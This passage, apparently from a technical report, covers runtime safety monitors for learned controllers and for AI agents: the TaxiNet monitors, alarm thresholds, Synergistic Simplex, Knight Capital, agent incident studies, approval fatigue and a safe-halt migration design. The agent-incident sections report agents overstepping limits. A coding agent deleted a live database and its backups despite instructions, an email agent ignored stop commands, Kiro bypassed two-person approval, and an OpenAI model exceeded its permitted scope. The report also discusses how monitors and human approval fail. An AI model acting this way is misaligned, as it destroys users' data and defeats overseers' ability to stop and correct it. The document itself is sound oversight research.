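All of these methods let the learned controller operate closer to the true limit, which leaves less room for errors in the model. The delivery robot's longer prediction time gave up some of that freedom to leave more room for errors. Jäger and colleagues found the setting by experiment, and they want to replace it with a proof that includes wheel slip and motor delays. Until such a proof exists for a particular machine, its designers should extend the boundary only after injecting faults on the real hardware, because the delivery robot passed 1,000 simulated runs with a setting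 that failed on the road.

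## Detecting failures of learned perception

When a neural network estimates a machine's state from camera images, its mistakes can cause errors in a Simplex monitor too. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centreline. If it is 6 metres away but the network estimates 1 metre, a monitor that relies on this estimate will let the network keep steering.

A monitor can compare the network's estimate with an independent measurement from another sensor or a simpler algorithm. It can check whether successive estimates are consistent with each other and with physics. It can also test whether the current image is out of distribution, or unfamiliar, meaning that it does not resemble the network's training images.

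| Check | Sign of trouble during taxiing | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | GPS puts the aircraft 6 m from the centreline and the network puts it 1 m away | An error common to both, such as dirt on a shared camera |
| Consistency | The estimated position jumps 3 m sideways in a tenth of a second | An error that is steady or grows slowly |
| Unfamiliar input | It is snowing, and the training images all show clear weather | A mistake on an ordinary-looking image |

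Consistency checks often need only simple physics. In the taxiing problem in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), a Cessna moves at 5 m/s. If it points 10 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts sideways at 5 × sin 10°, or about 0.87 m/s, so a 3-metre sideways jump in its estimated position in a tenth of a second must be an error. The wheel-speed check that finally stopped Cruise's car was also a consistency check.

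### The taxiing experiments

Boeing developed an experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), its neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees, and a controller used these estimates to steer. A similar network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) had more than two million adjustable parameters.

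The aerospace company Collins built a safety system around a network of this kind. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents it as a way to use learned components that current certification methods cannot handle. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimated the distance from the centreline without the network:

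- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. The system preferred this estimate.
- The vision monitor found the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over when GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and its estimate could reset the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The system used it only when both were unavailable.

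The inertial monitor came last, presumably because its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data. The result helped determine when the network could resume after an intervention. The system chose between three commands (normal speed, slow and halt) by predicting how far from the centreline the aircraft would be when it stopped.

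To imitate defective networks, the team trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents individual runs, which show that the design can work but not how often it would miss a failure or stop needlessly.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) also describes tests on a small aircraft. The safety software steered the aircraft around obstacles it detected. When the camera feed became noisy or obscured, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA gives no failure rates either.

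GPS and a line detector may locate the aircraft accurately enough for a monitor but not accurately enough to replace the network, because checking whether the aircraft is getting close to the edge takes less accuracy than steering smoothly. For tasks such as recognising a pedestrian, a simple algorithm may not be good enough even for a monitor. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can always build monitors that are easier to verify than the network.

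Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, suggest that a monitor for TaxiNet should use neither the camera images nor the network's output. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, on 500 simulated runs to predict when the aircraft would stray more than 2.5 metres from the centreline. The first version used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow confused the network and the aircraft left the runway in most simulations.

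In many simulations, the aircraft still ran off the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The researchers added data on skid marks, and the new monitor switched to a backup controller after 10 time steps on such a stretch, which brought the aircraft back to the centre. But the simulator supplied the skid-mark data. A real aircraft would need a map of the marks or a camera to find them, and a camera would bring back some of the dependence the researchers wanted to avoid. The line detector in Collins's system would probably also struggle where skid marks cover the centreline.

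Automatic taxiing systems are still experimental. Boeing (2025) tested one on a Cessna at a NASA site and expects pilots to monitor it constantly, as they do an autopilot. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also demonstrated machine-learning versions in a project with the EU's aviation safety agency to work out what regulators should require. Vision may be the hardest part to approve. Cofer (2023) writes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that neural networks are good at perception, but that it is also their hardest use to verify.

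### Setting the alarm threshold

A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually gives each image a score, and engineers choose how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, studied this choice with a network for taxiing aircraft that was trained on clear mornings. In 20 simulated runs, the network's estimates were good until rain began after 20 seconds, then became so poor that the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

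Their method, an adaptation of conformal prediction, uses trial runs in which engineers know the aircraft's true position. In each run, they record the detector's score at the first moment when the network's error exceeds a chosen limit. They then set the threshold low enough to catch most of these failures. With 99 recorded failures and a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm at any score above the fifth lowest. The guaranteed upper limit on missed failures is then

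0.05 + 1/(99 + 1) = 6%.

The limit holds however poor the detector is, but a poor detector will need such a low threshold that it raises many false alarms. The method also needs examples of failure, at least 20 for a limit of 5% and at least 100 for a limit of 1%. Sinha and colleagues say this is orders of magnitude less data than retraining the network would take. The guarantee weakens if conditions differ from those in the trial runs, so a guarantee based on trials in rain may not apply in snow.

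### One dangerous second in 10,000

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a monitor on a car checks the camera once a second, and one second in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of dangerous seconds and 1% of safe ones (all of these are invented figures). In 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and

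9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms.

If every alarm stops the car, there are about 100 false stops for each true one, and the car stops needlessly about every 100 seconds.

The monitor could wait for five alarms in a row before acting. If its errors are independent, the chance of false alarms on five checks in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But confirmation takes four more seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 80 metres. And when a danger lasts more than five checks, the chance that the first five all raise alarms is only 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

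Errors in successive images are rarely independent, because a confusing shadow usually stays in view for a while. Suppose false alarms still take up 1% of the time, but each has a 90% chance of continuing into the next second. Then 10,000 seconds contain about 10 episodes of false alarms, and 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of them last at least five seconds. Waiting for five consecutive alarms would cut false stops only from about 10 to between 6 and 7. Misses can cluster in the same way, and waiting longer doesn't help with a hazard that the detector cannot recognise.

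Requiring two different monitors to agree may work better. If each has the same error rates and their errors are independent, they raise a joint false alarm about once in 10,000 seconds and detect about 90% of dangers, with no added delay. Errors are more likely to be independent between a camera and a GPS receiver than across five consecutive pictures from one camera, but independence still needs testing.

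### Unfamiliar inputs and actual failures

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is only an indirect way to predict a learned controller's failures, because the controller can often handle an unfamiliar image and can also fail on a familiar one.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 15 detectors in six environments. The best had an average AUROC of 0.958, which is roughly the chance that the detector gives an abnormal moment a higher score than a normal one. That may not be good enough for an automatic stop. If the scores for normal and abnormal moments follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC catches only about 55% of abnormal moments at a false alarm rate of 1%. Catching 95% would raise the false alarm rate to about 21%. The detector in the invented example is much better than this.

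Research on robots has tested more directly whether unfamiliar states predict failure. *SAFE* (2025) reports that the two best failure detectors in an earlier comparison both used a learned network to detect unfamiliar states, so unfamiliarity has some value for predicting failures. But these methods treat any departure from successful runs as a failure, while *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that recent controllers can often handle brief, mild departures. Its predictor checks for several unfamiliar observations in a row combined with high uncertainty about what action to take.

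In robot navigation tests, *InFeR* (2025) found that detectors based on reconstructing the camera image had trouble recognising a blocked path when there were few visual features. A plain wall, for example, is easy to reconstruct even though the robot cannot drive through it. One of the detectors also raised false alarms about fine visual detail.

A detector trained on examples of failure addresses this more directly, but may not work on a new task. *ActProbe* (2026) attributes this to the controller's internal signals, which mix the scene's appearance with the controller's behaviour. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) also finds that such detectors transfer poorly, and that detectors of unfamiliar inputs tend to memorise their training tasks. Both papers propose alternatives, which is a reason to stress these weaknesses.

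The evidence supports using these detectors as one warning among several. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, similarly calls for redundant monitoring and notes that even a component that works 99% of the time can cause serious hazards.

### Synergistic Simplex

*Synergistic Simplex* pairs a learned driving system with a simple obstacle detector that uses lidar. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This limits how fast the car can safely drive. Suppose the detector can find a half-metre obstacle from 30 metres away, and the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. Its highest safe speed is 15 m/s, because at that speed it travels 7.5 metres during the delay and 22.5 metres while braking.

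Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop whenever the lidar detector finds a critical obstacle that the learned system has missed. Because it has no data on lanes, it also stops for harmless objects beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex*, a later version, reduces these stops by passing information in both directions.

When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it the verified position of the obstacle and requests a new plan. The safety layer checks the new plan and brakes if that plan is also unsafe. The learned system also sends the safety layer its estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and does not respond to anything further away.

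Using a learned output in the safety layer is risky because a mistake in that output could disable both layers. The design therefore allows only outputs that do not feed into the learned obstacle detector or depend on it. Lane detection qualifies, but an image-processing step that the obstacle detector relies on does not. The proof guarantees that the car will not hit an obstacle if obstacle detection is the only part that fails, the sensors work, the car stays below its safe speed, and the obstacle is stationary or moving away from the car. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian crossing the car's path, as in Tempe.

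The two designs differ when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error has a 50% chance of causing an unsafe outcome, an unchecked obstacle error also has a 50% chance, and a lane error has a 20% chance of misleading the safety layer. By the paper's formulas, the chance of an unsafe outcome is 75% for the learned system alone, 50% with Perception Simplex and

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%

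with *Synergistic Simplex*.

How often the two fail together therefore matters, but the paper does not measure it. Its independence condition concerns how data flows inside the software. In the main experiment, one learned system estimated both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so fog or glare could affect both estimates. The paper argues that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. That is often true, but a brief lane error on a straight road might do no harm unless it also made the safety layer ignore a stopped lorry.

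The main tests used a driving simulator with clear weather and no other traffic. The researchers recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the system had failed to see it. They ran each set-up 10 times and ended a run if emergency braking stopped the car.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane | Average time for completed routes |
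|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| *Synergistic Simplex*, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The lane information clearly reduced needless stops, although three of the ten runs still ended early. Ten runs without a collision are too few to show that collisions are rare, so the safety claim depends mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

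The learned system in this simulator could not accept the safety layer's requests for a new plan, so the researchers tested that link separately with a different planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the car needed to brake. They have not yet tested both links together.

### Slowing down before stopping

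Collins's taxiing system and *Synergistic Simplex* both have a milder response than a full stop, so a monitor can act on weak evidence without forcing a stop at every false alarm. In the earlier example, the car could slow down at the first alarm and stop after the fifth. If each false alarm delayed the car by five seconds, 100 of them would add about 500 seconds to a trip of nearly three hours, which is annoying but much better than stopping 100 times in traffic.

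Slowing down also makes waiting safer. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s but only 10 metres from 10 m/s. In the taxiing system, the command to slow down gave the network more time to improve its estimate and the monitors more time to reduce their uncertainty.

The system can also keep driving with wider margins. Sinha and colleagues' controller allows for a chosen amount of error in the network's estimates. If an aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline and the controller allows for errors of 1 metre, it can use 4 metres on each side. Allowing for errors of 3 metres leaves only 2 metres, but the system can then tolerate worse estimates before it needs the fallback. This works on a wide runway but much less well in a narrow lane.

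If the machine has to stop, it needs a safe place that it can reach without the failed camera. Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to land if it lost its vision while crossing a road. Their controller kept a landing place on the near side within reach until the drone could reach one on the far side. With a simpler controller that looked for a landing place only after the failure, the drone came down on the road.

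A mild response is unsuitable when the danger is immediate. If lidar detects a solid object directly ahead, the car should brake without waiting for other alarms to confirm it. Slowing down can also be dangerous on a motorway, where the car behind may not expect it. Designers should record every slowdown, because a car that slows slightly more often each week may have a failing camera.

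## Trading software and AI agents: automatic halts and human approval

Software can do a lot of damage before anyone understands what is wrong. On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes and no automatic limit stopped it. AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out actions such as editing files or buying goods, can also act faster than people can follow. Their designers often rely on a person to approve actions or press a stop button.

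### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges until it had filled the whole order. Knight was adding code for a new trading programme that began that day. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades, so Power Peg no longer stopped when it had filled an order, and Knight did not retest the rest of the function.

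A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

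From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They could not quickly find the cause because the account collected trades from several sources. The router kept trading while the technology team investigated. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a fault, but here it restored the dangerous earlier version, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

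Several automatic checks could have ended this much sooner. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault as soon as the router bought more shares than a customer had ordered. The account also had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block new orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion)/2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second,

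so an enforced limit would have stopped the router within about a second at that rate. Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a monitoring screen that raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so the idea was not new to the company.

A halt would have delayed genuine orders, because the router handled about 1% of trading in US-listed shares. It would also have left Knight holding whatever it had already bought. Those drawbacks are small compared with an average loss of about $10 million a minute. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks, according to an SEC press release (2013).

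### What users of agents could see, stop and undo

An AI agent may carry out hundreds of actions between instructions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* how these agents had failed the people who used or encountered them. They searched 3,754 records in two public incident databases, checked 950 candidates against the original reports and kept 695.

Two researchers grouped the failures into 12 types, revising the definitions over more than 16 rounds. They also labelled 453 incidents low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and 242 high autonomy, meaning the system worked by itself between points of human involvement. The table shows the six types most relevant to seeing, stopping and undoing a failure. An incident can count under more than one type.

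| | Type of failure | All incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Users could not tell what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |
| See | Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 152 | 38 |
| Stop | Users could not easily pause or restrict the agent | 81 | 36 |
| Stop | The failure was visible, but too late to prevent its effect | 60 | 54 |
| Stop | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
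| Undo | Those affected could not reverse or repair the harm | 42 | 20 |

High-autonomy and low-autonomy incidents differed most clearly in the time available to intervene. The failure became visible too late to stop in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), but in only 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (about 1%). In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, so a stop button would have been almost useless.

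In another case, a user noticed an agent deleting emails from her inbox and rightly tried to stop it, but the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues found that working controls were often outside the system people used to give instructions. They also found few options between letting an agent continue and switching it off completely.

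All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy. The researchers conclude that the outcome depends heavily on how a company deploys a model: how much the agent does between human checks, whether a check comes before the important step, and whether anyone can reverse that step. Their conclusion is convincing about the time available to intervene, because a better model does not give people more of it. But the researchers did not compare different models deployed in the same way, so the incidents do not show how much the model matters.

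The counts also do not show how common each failure is, because they come from publicly reported cases, which over-represent dramatic failures and exclude those that a company caught quietly. In a random sample of 280 records outside the candidate list, 23 should have qualified, which suggests that the search missed about 230 relevant records overall. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure types is more reliable than the counts.

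### Approval, stop buttons and automatic limits

A properly designed agent that needs approval before each action does nothing if nobody responds, whereas an agent with only a stop button continues until someone notices a problem. But the person approving must make a sound decision every time, and the prompt may not contain enough information to make one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an approval prompt had failed to make the action's effect clear, often because it showed only a command.

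Automatic limits can stop an agent without waiting for a person to understand the situation. Each kind of limit covers different failures, as some of the incidents Wang and colleagues collected show.

| Automatic limit | What it could prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | A long series of unwanted purchases | One small purchase: an agent asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen for about $31 |
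| Rate | Most of the 200 email deletions | A single command that deletes a database |
| Scope | The egg purchase, if the agent could only search | Damage to files the agent may legitimately change |
| Irreversible operations | Deletion of a database and its backups | Many small changes that are each easy to reverse but hard to untangle together |

A combination of limits therefore works better than any single one. The user of a shopping agent might let it search freely, cap its spending at $50 a day and require approval for its first order from a new shop. Having the payment system enforce these limits matters more than the exact figures.

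A limit written into the agent's instructions is much weaker than an enforced one. One founder told a coding agent to make no changes, and it deleted his company's live database anyway. Enforcement also fails if the agent has too much access. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's permissions, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An agent should therefore have its own, narrower permissions.

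*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones automatically, and asks a person about the rest. It sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether they are reversible. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, uses a similar rule based on scope. Its agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but it needs approval to submit a job or write elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because the files there include the agent's own permission settings.

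A sandbox, which confines the agent to part of a computer, can remove many approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut the prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. The boundary must be set correctly, and the agent can still damage anything inside it. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was too strict, too loose or both. Users may turn off a sandbox that keeps blocking legitimate work.

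### Measuring approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Software practitioners described this in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), saying they grew less careful and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, automatic approval of the agent's actions contributed to the reported problem.

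Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of reviewer fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. According to a blog post by Hyrax, people in Anthropic's test blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline.

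Even so, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, or 11%. If people and the classifier made independent errors, using both would leave

0.11 × 0.864 ≈ 9.5%

undetected, so adding a person to check every command would help only slightly. These figures are second-hand, they come from a company with an interest in the result, and they omit how often the classifier blocked safe commands. The gap is still large enough to make routine human approval look like a poor main defence. Anthropic made automatic review the default on several of its plans in August 2026.

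People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users reject an agent's overall plan 39% of the time, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command. Some users who turn off individual prompts still pay attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users enabled automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

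### Whether agents push people out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that user fatigue is only part of the problem. A person supervising an agent has to follow its plan, judge its actions and predict their effects while doing their own work, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can review it. The paper also extends Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to people who may never have learned to do the task without an agent.

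Human approval of AI agents' actions carries a risk that Bainbridge's operators did not face, because developers can use the approvals as training data. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training may reward agents for producing more confident summaries, which are even easier to approve unchecked.

The paper considers the objections that people will adapt, that better explanations will solve the problem, and that better-behaved agents will make supervision unnecessary. Its reply to the second is the strongest. People also have to read the explanations, which can be wrong or too persuasive. The first objection is harder to dismiss, because much of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and not from long-term studies of people supervising agents. The training loop is also plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate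 it.

Several of its remedies are useful even if the loss of skill turns out to be modest. People could review a finished group of changes instead of approving each one, take breaks, and regularly do some of the work unaided. A company could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch, as a proof test for the human part of a backup. However, staff may reasonably object to constant monitoring, and a planted error must never reach a live system.

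### How OpenAI paused an agent and restored access

A single action can look harmless even when it is part of a sequence that nobody would approve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes this problem in a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes exceeded its permitted scope in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

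Before restoring access, the company built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can automatically pause a session and alert the user, who can inspect the session while the model is stopped and let it continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of earlier situations, though the reruns did not always reproduce the original behaviour. The monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions than the old safeguards, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited internal access and has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. However, it gave no detection or false-alarm rates, and a monitor's records can't show everything it missed. OpenAI made the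 first version deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt less often.

### When a halt does harm

Stopping an agent is safe only if the systems it was working on can remain as it left them. Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts between two databases and deletes each old record before writing the new one. A halt between the two steps loses an account. If the agent wrote the new record first, the same halt would leave a duplicate, which is much easier to fix.

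Other services may also depend on the agent. If it renews security certificates or assigns repair crews, a sudden halt can cause failures hours later. These services need a simpler replacement for the agent or a person ready to take over, as the backup controller does in a Simplex system.

A halt that closes the program can also erase the record of what the agent did, if that record is only in the agent's memory. Asking the agent afterwards is unreliable too. In 68% of the harmful cases in which Zhong and colleagues could determine its reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A separate system should keep the log.

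The best order is usually to block new actions, complete or reverse the current step, save the log and then withdraw the agent's access. If the current step is harmful, such as sending out private data, it is better to cut off access immediately.

### A database migration that can stop safely

Suppose a company asks an agent to convert 10 million customers' phone numbers to a new format. The figures in this example are invented.

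1. A separate system makes a backup and restores it on a spare machine to check that it works. The agent has no permission to delete the backup.
2. The agent adds a column for the new numbers. The website still reads the old column, but from now on it saves any change to both.
3. The agent converts the numbers in 100 batches of 100,000. Each batch is a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all.
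4. After each batch, a separate program checks the results and records a checkpoint. It halts the agent if the number of changed rows is wrong, if the agent touches another table, or if a batch takes five times as long as usual.
5. When all the batches are done, the website starts reading the new column. Both columns stay up to date for a week.
6. The agent requests approval to delete the old column. If nobody approves within four hours, the system refuses and cancels the agent's permission to delete it.

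Suppose the program halts the agent during batch 38. The database discards the unfinished batch, leaving 3.7 million converted numbers. Customers notice nothing, because the website is still reading the old column. Staff can fix the problem and resume at batch 38, or undo the migration by removing the new column. If the agent had overwritten the old numbers without checkpoints, staff would have a mixture of formats and no reliable record of which numbers it had converted.

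Restoring the full backup would be a last resort. If the backup is from 2 a.m., staff find the fault at 5 a.m. and the shop receives 200 orders a minute, the restored database will be missing 36,000 orders. Restoring the backup also would not recall emails or payments already sent. Staff should test the rollback before the migration starts, since Knight's attempt to return to an earlier version spread the fault.

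The whole migration needs only one human approval, so the request is more likely to get proper attention. It should include what the agent will delete, whether the checks passed and whether anyone can undo the deletion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause when a user does not respond. Here, treating four hours without a response as a refusal is better than pausing indefinitely, because an approval given three days later would rely on old checks. A refusal only takes up some storage and slows updates slightly. Refusing by default would be worse for a car at a dark traffic light, as Waymo's experience with overloaded remote staff showed.

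The agent also makes the request between transactions. If it asked in the middle of one, the database might block other programs from changing the same records while the agent waited for an answer.

Zhong and colleagues built a similar protection for ordinary files, called YoloFS. It keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts or rejects them, and the agent cannot accept its own changes. It also saves a snapshot after each command so that the agent can undo a mistake. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was 99% both with and without YoloFS, but users had to respond less often with it.

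This addresses a serious weakness, because 40% of the harmful cases with a known outcome could not be fully reversed. But a user can accept a long list of changes without reading it, and restoring a snapshot does not make a leaked password secret again. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats human intervention and automatic backups differently in high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants.

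| | Article 14 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Human oversight | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Relevant requirement | People must be able to intervene or stop the system, as appropriate and proportionate, so that it halts in a safe state | The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults |
| Method it mentions | A stop button or similar procedure | Technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans |

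Article 14's reference to a safe state is useful because a button that stopped the migration agent halfway through an unprotected change might not meet that requirement. Article 15 lists backup plans only as one possible way to achieve robustness, so it does not always require an automatic halt. Neither article limits how long a system may wait for a person to respond.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules of this kind contain little about whether people can realistically do what is required of them at each decision. A provider could test this by measuring how often overseers catch planted errors and how quickly they stop the system.

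The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Articles 14 and 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Even then, these articles may not require the developer of a general coding agent to provide a safe halt, since being able to delete a database does not by itself make such an agent high-risk.
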